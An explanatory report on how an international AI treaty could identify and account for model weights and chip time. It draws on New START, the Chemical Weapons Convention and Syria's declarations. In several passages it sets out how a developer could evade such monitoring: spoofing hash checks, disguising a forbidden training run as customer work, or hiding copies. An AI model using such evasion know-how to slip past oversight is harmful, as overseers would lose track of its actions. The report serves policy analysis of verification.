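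On a submarine's deck, it was hard to put the number "directly on" the launch tube, as the annex required. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013) records that in November 2013 the two sides agreed that the owner could put the number on a sign attached to a stand or cone next to the hatch. If the crew put up a temporary shelter over the hatch for the inspection, the sign had to be visible inside it. An inspector on deck therefore read the owner's statement of which missile lay below and could compare it with the database.

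### Why an ordinary number could be enough

Unlike the tag that Sandia designed, a sign on a cone could be copied or moved by the owner in seconds. In *Tags*, a chapter on limiting conventional forces in Europe, Fetter and Garwin saw that numbers painted on tanks would be easy to counterfeit if inspectors read them only from a distance. They still thought the numbers would help, because inspectors who sampled enough tanks would eventually find the same number on two of them.

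New START's inspectors had a stronger check, because the database linked each number to a type of missile, a location and a status. Suppose a government declares missiles 1 to 50 at Base A and 51 to 100 at Base B, then secretly builds one more and paints "17" on it. If the extra missile goes to Base B, an inspector who reads "17" there will see that the database lists missile 17 at Base A. If it goes into storage at Base A, inspectors can find two missiles with the same number. If the government hides it outside the declared kinds of sites, that breaks the treaty whatever number is on the missile.

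The forged number would help only if the government could move the extra missile in and out of declared sites unnoticed. That was difficult because the missile weighed many tons and the rules restricted movement at a site once an inspection was coming. The other side also watched by satellite and received notice when a new solid-fueled missile left its factory. The identifier could be simple because the missiles' locations, their number and the factory's output were hard to fake.

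A secure tag would still have prevented one kind of cheating. Between visits, an owner could have put a listed missile's number on a secret missile and sent that missile to a declared repair shop in place of the listed one. New START's inspectors would have had trouble noticing, since both missiles would be the same type. But the owner would have gained little, because the listed missile would then have had to stay hidden.

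The treaty on conventional forces in Europe covered far more equipment, including tanks, guns and aircraft. In 1991 the contractor behind Hill and colleagues' report judged that the parties were unlikely to agree to any tagging of this equipment, or even to tracking it by serial number. The contractor recommended recording manufacturers' numbers mainly when an army destroyed or converted equipment.

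AI models provide little of the outside evidence that made New START's identifiers useful. Satellite images can show a data center but not which weights are inside, and a developer can move a model without moving anything visible. A model's identifier therefore has to be harder to misuse than a painted number.

### A label and a hash

A developer could identify a model by a label it chooses, such as a product name with a version number, or by a hash of the weights.

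The label is closer to New START's identifier, since the owner picks it, applies it and promises not to reuse it. It also stays the same when the contents change, which helps with a list that governments consult over several years. But nothing ties a label to particular weights, so a developer could swap the weights without changing the list.

A hash is computed from a file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. A file that holds only the character "1" gives a string beginning 6b86b273, while one that holds only "2" gives a string beginning d4735e3a. The two strings have no visible similarity, even though the files differ by only one character. Exact copies of a file give the same string on any computer.

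A hash identifies the contents of a file, even one with several billion weights, but it doesn't distinguish one copy from another. A missile's identifier belongs to the individual missile and stays the same even after mechanics replace a part.

A hash does very well on two of Fetter and Garwin's three requirements. It needs no glue to attach it to a file, and nobody can transfer it to a different one. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation to check that the hash is genuine. The method is public, as the designers of the START tags wanted theirs to be, and nobody knows a way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. The hash also reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a developer could declare it without giving away the model, although a government that already had a copy, perhaps a stolen one, could use the hash to confirm what it had.

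Hashes don't meet the remaining requirement, that there be only as many tags as allowed items, because every copy of a model's weights has the same hash. A treaty could use hashes to ban models that are not on a list, but not to limit the number of copies of a listed model.

Even for a ban on unlisted models, a hash is a fragile identifier. The reader for the reflective particle tag accepted any match above a set threshold, so a little dirt or a change in temperature did not have to cause a false alarm. But a hash matches only an exact copy of the file. A fine-tuned or compressed version of a listed model therefore gets a hash unrelated to the original's, as do the same weights saved in another file format.

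An unlisted hash on a server is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than an untagged missile at a base. It might belong to a forbidden model or to a listed one that somebody has since converted. A treaty could deal with this by requiring developers to list every file before they load it, but large developers would have to report constantly. Simple conversions that always give the same result are easier to handle, because an inspector can repeat them on the listed file and check whether the output has the unknown hash. This would not work well for fine-tuning, because the inspector would need the training data and might still not get exactly the same weights.

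An inspector can read a missile's number from across a hangar, but needs a computer with access to the weights to calculate a model's hash. If the developer's own computer does the calculation, a dishonest developer could program it to print the listed hash regardless of which file it holds. Fetter and Garwin called this kind of deception spoofing, and warned that it was hardest to prevent when the inspector read a tag remotely. But the developer might not let a foreign government's software access its weights.

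### Signing a model that is stored in many files

Developers store a model's weights with other files, such as configuration settings and the tokenizer, which breaks text into the units the model processes. Using the right weights with the wrong settings could change how the model behaves, so an identifier should cover all of these files.

Software publishers have a standard solution, the signed manifest. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends one for AI models. It works in four steps:

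1. A program computes a hash for each file and writes the hashes in a list, the manifest.
2. It puts the list into an agreed order and format. It can then compute a hash of the list, the root hash, which stands for the whole model.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the list since.
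4. Whoever receives the model computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. If one file does not match, the check fails.

Suppose a model has 30 weights files and two others, so its manifest has 32 lines. If the developer retrains part of the model and only the seventeenth file changes, only line 17 and the root hash change. An inspector can see at once that the model differs from the declared one and which file changed. This would be useful if a treaty allowed changes to some parts, such as the settings, without a new entry.

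The parties would have to agree on one way of preparing the manifest, because the same weights stored as 60 files would produce a different list and root hash. The Coalition's paper also allows publishers to compute separate hashes for parts of very large files, so two developers who split the same file at different points would get different results. This is a small technical matter, but a dispute over it could look like cheating.

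A signature shows who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. The Coalition for Secure AI builds its approach on this distinction. A publisher can sign a statement that the files have certain hashes, that it built the model from certain data, or that the model reached a certain score on a test. The recipient decides whether to trust the publisher, and can stop trusting one that turns out to have lied. Under a treaty, a signed manifest would make it hard for a developer to disown its declaration or quietly edit it later. Only the statement about hashes could be checked from the files alone. A claim about how much computing power went into training would need other evidence.

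The paper also recommends a new signature for every version made by retraining, fine-tuning, distilling or compressing a model. These signatures can link each version to its ancestors, which partly makes up for the versions' hashes being unrelated. However, the links depend on developers reporting the ancestors honestly. A developer could fine-tune a restricted model and sign the result as an entirely new one, and comparing the two hashes would not reveal the connection.

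Model signing is also designed for a different opponent, someone who tampers with files in transit between an honest publisher and an honest user. In arms control, the publisher is the party under suspicion, and its signature mostly proves that it signed the files. The hashes are useful in both situations, because an inspector who has the real files can check the hashes without relying on anyone's honesty.

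### Working practice in 2025 and 2026

Some companies already use these methods. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalog entry for one model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, listed a name, a version number, a modification date, a size of 131.43 gigabytes and a badge showing that the model was signed. A treaty's entry for a model could begin with much the same fields.

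The signatures follow a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The foundation's working group released version 1.0 of its signing tools in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format in June. The format keeps the manifest and signature in a file separate from the model, so a publisher can sign a model without altering it. According to OpenSSF, the working group has since tried out automatic signing at upload with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data.

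These tools mainly serve models that publishers release for others to run. The models that matter most for a treaty would probably be those that stay on a developer's own servers, where outsiders see only the answers. Sharif points out, in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that signing covers stored model files but not a running model's output. A customer therefore cannot tell from a signed file which model wrote an answer.

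Public logs add a record of when each model was signed. Sigstore, a free signing service, can issue a publisher a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, then store the signature and certificate in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this helps a company notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name. In a treaty, a log that nobody could rewrite would also stop a developer from backdating an entry after an inspector had found an undeclared model. But a public log would reveal every new version to competitors, so governments might prefer one that only the treaty's parties could read.

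The closest working example of a ban on unlisted items is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple promised in 2024 to publish the software for every production version of these servers and to record each version in a log that it can add to but not secretly alter (quoted in Willison, 2024). A phone sends a request only after the server proves cryptographically that it is running software listed in the log. The phone does the job of Fetter and Garwin's inspector for every request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any way for staff to load extra software while a server is running, because doing so would make the earlier check worthless.

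In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, whose machines it does not own. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The ledger resembles New START's database more than the software log does, because it lists individual machines, while the log identifies programs by their contents. A treaty could combine the two kinds of record and extend them to weights. An entry recording that weights with a certain hash are running on a certain machine would come close to identifying one running copy.

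Apple's arrangement is easier than a treaty would be, because Apple wants the check to work. It writes the list, approves the software and makes the phones. A developer with a model to hide would run it on machines outside the ledger, and no phone would contact them. Rival governments would also have to trust the chips that produce the proof. Apple guards against a compromised supplier by requiring evidence from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. The suppliers it names for the Google system are NVIDIA, Intel and Google, all American, so a second vendor's evidence would do little to reassure Beijing.

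## Declaring things that cannot be tagged one by one

Chemicals carry no serial numbers, and workers can divide a batch among drums, blend it with another or turn it into a different chemical. The Chemical Abstracts Service of the American Chemical Society assigns registry numbers, but each number identifies a substance rather than a batch. All triethanolamine, for example, has the number 102-71-6. A registry number is therefore much like the hash of a model's weights, which is the same for every copy.

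The Chemical Weapons Convention's duties apply to things that officials can locate or add up: plant sites, yearly quantities and trade between countries. Only the sites have their own identifiers. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a guide for governments, each country should give every plant site a code and keep using it. OPCW staff can then recognize known sites and avoid inspecting them unnecessarily.

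### Three schedules and a fourth category

The convention's three schedules rank the chemicals that the OPCW monitors, roughly by military relevance and commercial use. The British authority that carries out the convention describes them in its guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (UKNA, 2016). Schedule 1 contains chemicals that countries have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and precursors (the ingredients for making them) with limited commercial use. One common flame retardant is a mixture of two Schedule 2 chemicals. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry needs in large quantities and that are either precursors or have been used as weapons by armies. One of them, chloropicrin, is a fumigant.

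The fourth category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk, because the same equipment might be able to make toxic ones. The rules are stricter for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that occur in nerve agents and mustard gas.

Each category has a threshold above which a government must declare a site and, usually, a higher one above which the OPCW may inspect it. The table's counts of sites and inspections come from OPCW (2025), the organization's report on its work in 2024.

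| Category | Declaration threshold per year | Inspection threshold per year | Sites declared | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | In general, 100 grams | The same | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
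| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one compound with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

Inspection thresholds are ten times the declaration thresholds only for Schedule 2 chemicals, although NACWC's *Thresholds*, a page from India's national authority, describes this as the general rule. Because the inspection thresholds are higher, the OPCW learns about many sites it will not routinely visit. A country declares a plant that makes 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, for example, but inspectors would visit it only under some other rule.

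The OPCW concentrates its visits on the most dangerous chemicals. At the 2024 rate, an average Schedule 1 facility would be inspected every two and a half years, and an average plant in the fourth category every 32 years. Declaring takes more work than being inspected. The British authority contacts about 350 organizations a year to collect information for declarations, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A treaty limited to the most capable AI models would involve far fewer companies.

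Many of the declared figures are deliberately vague. A Schedule 3 plant reports only which of five ranges its output falls in, from "30 to 200 tonnes" to "above 100,000 tonnes". This gives inspectors an idea of the plant's scale without giving competitors its exact production figures.

### A ban that does not depend on the list

The schedules determine what governments declare, but the ban covers more than the scheduled chemicals. Under Article II of the treaty text that the OPCW publishes, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, call this rule the General Purpose Criterion. They apply it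 to tear gas, which is on no schedule but counts as a toxic chemical, so whether it is a weapon depends on why a government holds it. Chlorine is also unscheduled, and a water company may own tonnes of it, but it is a chemical weapon when an army puts it in a bomb.

Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the definition also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose, which inspectors can sometimes check. A laboratory can plausibly claim that it needs a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes.

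The criterion also means that the ban covers chemicals missing from the schedules. Governments first amended the schedules in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. Weapons made from those chemicals had been illegal since the convention entered into force, so the amendment only brought the chemicals under the declaration rules.

Because AI models change quickly, a treaty could combine a list that determines what developers declare with a general ban on training or using any model for a prohibited purpose. The condition about quantities would be hard to apply to models, because the number of copies would not suggest a purpose. A company that repairs software and a group that attacks it might each need one copy of the same model. Chip time might suggest a purpose in extreme cases. If a developer declared only a small translation service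 but kept 50,000 chips busy day and night, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing.

### How the OPCW matches exports with imports

When a chemical crosses a border, two governments have a record of it. The OPCW compares their figures, which gives it a check on each government that does not depend on that government's honesty. For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, governments report yearly totals for each trading partner, not single shipments. The comparison works as follows:

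1. A government agency collects figures from companies, customs officers or licensing offices, and adds up the country's imports and exports of each chemical for the calendar year.
2. If a total exceeds the threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical, the government declares it and breaks it down by partner country. For a partner with a smaller share, it can simply write "<30 tonnes".
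3. OPCW staff compare the exporter's figure with the importer's. If the two differ by more than the threshold, the staff record a "transfer discrepancy".
4. The OPCW writes to both governments. Each letter lists only the discrepancies that involve its recipient, and gives each one a reference key, so that officials can discuss it without revealing classified details.
5. Each government checks its own records, asks the companies involved and, if necessary, contacts the other government. If it finds a mistake, it amends its declaration.

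In an example from the handbook, one country reports exporting 20 tonnes of triethanolamine to another, which reports importing 100 tonnes. The 80-tonne gap exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so both governments receive a letter. If the figures had been 80 and 100 tonnes, neither would have received one.

Most of the larger transfers fail this test. For 2023, governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between member states, 807 of them above the threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807, or 70 percent, involving 89 countries. The rate has barely changed in years. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports 581 discrepancies among 817 transfers for 2019, or 71 percent.

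The known causes of mismatched declarations are mostly mundane. Some countries lack laws that let officials collect the data, and some traders have never heard of the convention. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two governments report it in different years. A trader and its customer may both declare the same import. An official may enter 15,000 kilograms as 15,000 tonnes, or use the country code for Swaziland (SWZ) instead of Switzerland (CHE). The flame retardant mentioned earlier causes mismatches every year because the mixture and its two ingredients each have their own registry number, and exporters and importers often declare different ones. Late filing causes temporary gaps, since a government's figures can't be compared until its partner files. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 countries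 that declared their 2025 activities by the deadline, compared with 101 that had eventually done so for 2024.

Governments tried to fix one cause in 2008, when they agreed on voluntary definitions of "import" and "export". Under these, an import comes from the country that dispatched the chemical, regardless of where it was made or which ports it passed through. Later figures suggest that this did not help much. Secrecy laws in some countries also slow the work by preventing them from sharing trade data with other governments.

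Reports of Schedule 1 transfers match far better. Governments report each transfer individually, and for 2023 both sides had reported 28 of the 29. This is partly because 29 shipments of highly controlled chemicals are much easier to track than thousands of ordinary commercial ones. But the difference still suggests that a treaty should ask for detailed reports on a few important items and use yearly totals only where necessary.

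A high rate of innocent mismatches makes cheating somewhat harder to detect. If a government diverted 80 tonnes of a chemical on its way to a customer, the gap would be one of several hundred, and officials would probably look first for a typing error. Matching declarations also can't reveal a shipment that both the exporter and the importer leave out.

### Why a missing copy leaves no gap

Even if both governments hide a shipment of chemicals, the shipment still leaves less in the exporter's tanks. An accountant could find the loss with a simple balance:

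closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − consumption

A hypothetical plant that starts the year with 50 tonnes of a chemical, makes 100, imports 20, exports 30 and consumes 90 should have 50 tonnes at the end. If inspectors find only 35, the owner has to account for the missing 15. The convention does not collect enough information to do this calculation for whole countries, because national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals leave out consumption. At Schedule 2 plants, however, inspectors may examine records to check that nobody has diverted the chemical.

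Copies of a model are as alike as molecules of a chemical, but the balance does not work for copies because their number is not conserved. Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights at three declared sites and secretly sends a copy abroad. Inspectors who visit the three sites will still find all three copies, with hashes that match the declaration, because sending a file does not remove it from the sender's computer.

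The other terms of the balance don't work for model weights either. Running a model does not use up its weights, so there is no consumption to subtract. Copying them takes no raw material and little time, so inspectors have no inputs from which to estimate production. Comparing both sides' records of transfers could still catch careless or dishonest reporting by one side, for example if a foreign company declared receiving weights that the developer had not declared sending. But if both sides kept quiet, or a thief took the weights without the owner noticing, neither side's accounts would show the transfer.

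Thresholds are also less useful for copies of model weights. The convention can ignore small quantities of most chemicals because a weapons program usually needs much more, but even one copy of the weights matters, since it can run on as many chips as its holder can get.

### What developers could still declare

An AI treaty could still copy the convention's approach of declaring whatever officials can locate or count. Plausible candidates are the sites that hold weights, the models that may run at each data center, the number of running copies, and chip time.

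A list of sites that hold the weights would be the closest equivalent of the convention's list of plants. Each entry could give a site code, an operator and the hashes of the models there. Inspectors would know where to look, but the list would not help them find a copy kept anywhere else. Sharing this list would also be riskier than sharing the list of plants. The OPCW gives member states the names and addresses of declared plants on request, which does little harm because a thief gains little from knowing where a solvent factory is. A list of every building that holds a valuable model would help spies choose a target. The parties could limit that harm by allowing weights at only a few well-guarded sites, which would also make inspection easier.

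The parties could also list the models allowed to run at each declared data center. This would apply the previous section's ban on unlisted items to one building, where inspectors have some chance of enforcing it. The rules for Schedule 2 plants are a precedent, since inspectors there take samples to check that no undeclared scheduled chemicals are present. But even if the list held only hashes, the number and dates of its entries would show how many models a company was working on and how fast. Researchers also create far too many experimental versions to register each one. The convention generally lets a laboratory make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year without declaring it, and an AI treaty could likewise exempt any model that had used less than a fixed amount of chip time. The parties would have to set that amount low enough that a developer couldn't do serious work with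 an undeclared model.

Chip memory limits how many copies of a model can run at once, because each copy has to fit in it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If each chip had 200 gigabytes of memory, every copy would need at least five chips, and a data center with 10,000 chips could hold at most 2,000 copies. Inspectors could therefore reject a claim of 5,000 copies without looking at the software. But the limit depends on the software. If the developer compressed the weights to half a byte each, the same data center could hold 4,000 copies. The number of copies also does not measure how much people use a model, because one copy can answer many users at once.

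The count also rises and falls with demand during the day, so the parties would have to specify whether they meant the highest number or the average. Either figure would help competitors estimate a company's sales and costs, so the convention's ranges would suit this case well. A declaration of "1,000 to 10,000 copies" would show whether a company was running a model as a large service or a small trial, without revealing much about its customers.

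### Balancing chip time

Compute accounting relies on chip time, which works better than any count of copies because it is finite and nobody can use the same chip-hour twice. A data center with 10,000 chips can supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose its operator declares 45 million for training, 30 million for answering requests, and 8 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 4.6 million unexplained, about 5 percent of the total. If a forbidden training run would take 20 million chip-hours, this gap is too small to hide one. But if the same company had five data centers with gaps of that size, the unexplained time would total 23 million chip-hours. The parties would therefore need to add up a developer's gaps across all its sites, even though a run spread over distant buildings would be slower and harder to manage.

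Rented chips would make a form of transfer matching possible. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, sometimes in another country. The cloud company could declare the hours it supplied to each customer, and the customer could declare the hours it used. A treaty body could then compare the two figures, as the OPCW compares exports with imports. The analogy with chemicals holds here because hours sold to one customer are no longer available to another. If both companies left out a rental, those hours would be missing from the cloud company's own balance, just as an undeclared transfer would leave material missing from a chemical plant's.

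The OPCW's experience shows what such a scheme would have to settle before the first declarations. Each of these problems has a counterpart in the chemical trade:

- A cloud company and its customer might both declare the same hours as their own use, as traders and their customers sometimes do with imports.
- A training run might start in November and finish in February, so the parties would need to agree how to divide it between two years.
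- An hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one. The OPCW handles mixtures by counting only the chemical itself, so a plant that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65 percent solution reports 7.80 tonnes. A treaty could similarly convert all chip time into hours on a standard chip.

If the parties left these questions to each company, they could expect many innocent mismatches, which would make a real violation hard to pick out. But far fewer companies would need training than in the chemical trade, and data centers already keep detailed records to bill their customers.

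Accounting for chip time has two weaknesses. A developer could report a forbidden training run as ordinary work for customers, and the totals would still balance. Catching this would require evidence of what the chips were doing, perhaps from measuring devices. The balance also covers only declared chips, and undeclared ones could run anything, so the parties would need to track the chips themselves. Tracking chips is a more familiar problem, because they are physical objects that come from factories and can carry serial numbers.

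Confidentiality is harder to protect for chip time than for the number of running copies. The split between training and serving customers would show rivals a company's strategy, but reporting it in wide ranges would make the balance too imprecise to be useful. Governments send the OPCW full declarations, and it passes only some of the information on to other members. An AI inspectorate could similarly receive exact figures and publish ranges. If the United States and China exchanged declarations directly, as the parties to New START did, each government would see the other's exact figures.

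### Open weights

All of these declarations are weaker for a model whose weights are public. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and the weights became public on 4 November (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). A treaty could have listed the model that day by name, developer and file hashes, but no government could recall the copies people had downloaded.

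Download figures would not show who holds copies of a model. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, reports each model's recent downloads by counting requests for its files. One company whose servers fetch the same files every morning can therefore add thousands, while a copy passed on by hard drive adds nothing. The site also links models to modified versions that users upload, but this depends on users naming the original, and many modified versions are never made public. A treaty could use these numbers only as a rough sign of a model's popularity.

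Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not send Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it, apart from some weak mixtures and consumer products. To send Schedule 3 chemicals there, they generally need a certificate in which the receiving government names the final user, states the purpose and promises that nobody will pass the chemicals on. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, transfers them to every country at once, including those outside any treaty, and the developer usually does not know who receives them. A license can set conditions, but the developer has little chance of learning who breaks them.

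A declaration also can't cover changes that other people later make to the model. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A treaty entry could record the lower score, but it would not describe a version that someone else had since trained on the missing material.

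Declarations can still be useful before an open model's weights are published and when the model is used at large scale. Before publication, the developer still controls the weights. Twelve days passed between the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the release of its weights, which would have been enough time for a notification and perhaps some testing. Notice alone would not stop a release, so the parties would have to decide separately whether a government could object. After publication, a company that serves the model to millions of people needs many chips, and its chip time would appear in the balance like any other. A small group that runs a few copies on its own machines would probably never appear there.

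Open weights would also complicate the search for closed models. If inspectors found an unlisted file on a server, its owner could claim that it was a modified version of a public model, which anyone is allowed to have. Inspectors could test the claim by comparing the weights in the two files, since light retraining usually changes the weights only slightly. The comparison would be much less reliable after heavy retraining.

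## Making the first declaration

Once governments have agreed on what counts as one item and how to identify it, each has to list everything it holds on a particular date. This baseline matters more than any later report, because if a government leaves out a missile, the missile's later movements will be missing too and the record will still look consistent.

### New START's opening exchange

New START's parties spread the work of the first declaration over about a year. Within 45 days of signing the treaty in April 2010, they exchanged diagrams of every site that inspectors might visit. The main exchange of data and photographs was due on 22 March 2011, 45 days after the treaty entered into force. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that this interval gave each government time to sort its records into the treaty's new categories. Inspections could begin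 15 days after the exchange was due.

| Part of the database | What each side entered |
|---|---|
| Totals | The numbers that counted toward the three limits |
| Bases and other sites | Missiles, launchers and bombers at each site, with locations |
| Technical data | Characteristics of each type of missile and mobile launcher, with sizes for inspectors to check |
| Bomber features | Differences that let an observer tell one kind of bomber from another |
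| Inspection lists | Sites open to inspection, sites closed to it, and the airports and flight routes for inspectors |

The drafters had rules for special cases. A bomber visiting another airfield was listed at both its home base and its current location, but counted only at its home base. A submarine in a shipyard for overhaul stayed listed at its home base, because neither side could protect its secrets if inspectors entered a shipyard. In a blank space, three dashes meant that a country had no such item, and three asterisks meant that the item existed and the data would follow.

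The two governments also saved work by reusing data from START I. They carried over the technical characteristics of older missiles and did not rephotograph weapons they had already documented. A side that had never shown a missile type under START I had to exhibit it before inspections began, so that the other side could measure it and compare the results with the database.

A government could accept the other's data without agreeing that it was correct. Otherwise, a government that received a list with a mistake might have lost the right to object later. This rule also let the parties start on time, since neither had to settle every doubt about the other's figures first.

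### What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks of a new member

A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to file its first declarations. It must file even if it has no chemical weapons, according to *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000). A country with neither chemical weapons nor a chemical industry may never have to file anything else.

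The convention's annex, which the OPCW publishes, sets out in detail the contents of the declaration for a country that has chemical weapons. The government gives the total quantity of each chemical and a map of each storage site showing the bunkers. For each site it lists the types of munition, their size and number, and the weight of chemical in each. It identifies each chemical by its standard scientific name, structural formula and registry number, and gives the purity of bulk stocks if known.

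Two parts of this declaration have no counterpart in New START. One is a plan for destroying the weapons, with a schedule, sites and cost estimates. The other is a history, in which a government must declare any chemical weapons production plant it has had since 1 January 1946, and any transfer of weapons to or from another country since then that exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. If its records of transfers before 1970 are incomplete, a government may declare whatever information it still has and explain the gaps.

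The convention also freezes the stock. By the time a government files, it must have secured its storage sites and stopped moving weapons out of them, except to destroy them. Inspectors arrive promptly, count the munitions and seal the storage areas, so that nobody can remove a shell from a bunker the inspectors have already counted. Without the freeze, the declaration could be out of date before anyone checked it.

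Some governments go years without making a first declaration. Tonga's was due in July 2003, and the OPCW still had not received it 18 years later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022). Nobody suspects Tonga of hiding chemical weapons, but without a declaration the OPCW cannot carry out its checks there.

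### Syria's declaration, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and under the threat of American air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to the website Al-Bab (2025). *Syria's CW declaration*, a post on the blog The Trench, says the declaration included inventories of storage sites, with their munitions, agents and precursors, and information on the components of binary weapons, which combine two less toxic ingredients to make the poison. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, roughly a third more than outsiders had assumed it held.

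Ships carried Syria's declared chemicals out of the country in 2014 for destruction. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared. As Al-Bab points out, the OPCW had certified only what the government declared, but some people on social media concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

OPCW staff soon doubted that the list was complete, and from 2014 a special team worked through the gaps with Syrian officials. At the Barzah research site, for example, inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical that can form when a Schedule 1 chemical breaks down in water. Two years later, Syria still had not adequately explained it, according to Al-Bab (2020). By September 2021, Syria had amended its declaration 17 times as a result of investigators' discoveries, and 20 issues remained open (Al-Bab, 2021). A government correcting its own mistakes would normally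 report some of them before inspectors found them.

The attacks provided stronger evidence. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once around the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin by then. Fadel Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that the OPCW's Executive Council took the attacks as proof that the 2013 declaration had left out part of the program. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organization, the first time they had done this to a member.

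Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report dated 24 May, shows how much was missing:

- Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others.
- Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025 and thought that at least four of them might belong in the declaration.
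- Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.
- At several undeclared locations, inspectors had just found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets.
- Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site after Syria reported them, and the Syrian army was investigating.

Twelve years after Syria made its first declaration, the OPCW wrote that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete." It had resolved seven of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014. Security problems interrupted its visits to Syria, and at that pace it would need roughly seven years to see every location.

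Syria amended the declaration on 15 June 2026. Its foreign minister said the amendment added a production plant, two storage sites and munitions that the old government had hidden, according to Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026). Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, citing a "significant change in circumstances". Nineteen issues were still open. The 2021 decision required Syria to resolve them all first, but members had agreed in November 2025 that the council could act on the progress made. Restoring the rights rewarded a government that was cooperating, and showed that members can relax a condition they once called binding.

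In November 2026 the OPCW's new chief, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that in August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the undeclared stock, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014. Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, according to the state news agency report *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

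Syria is in effect making its first declaration again. Its foreign minister said that the country had handed over more than 100,000 documents, but that land mines, damaged sites and missing records were slowing the work. The old government had hidden or destroyed some records. Dallafior's predecessor had told the council in October 2025 that the visits would produce an updated inventory for the OPCW to verify, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025).

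### Libya and North Korea

Libya joined the convention in 2004 under Muammar Gaddafi and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. After his fall in 2011, the new authorities found and declared 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs holding another 1.3 tonnes. They finished destroying the country's mustard agent in early 2014.

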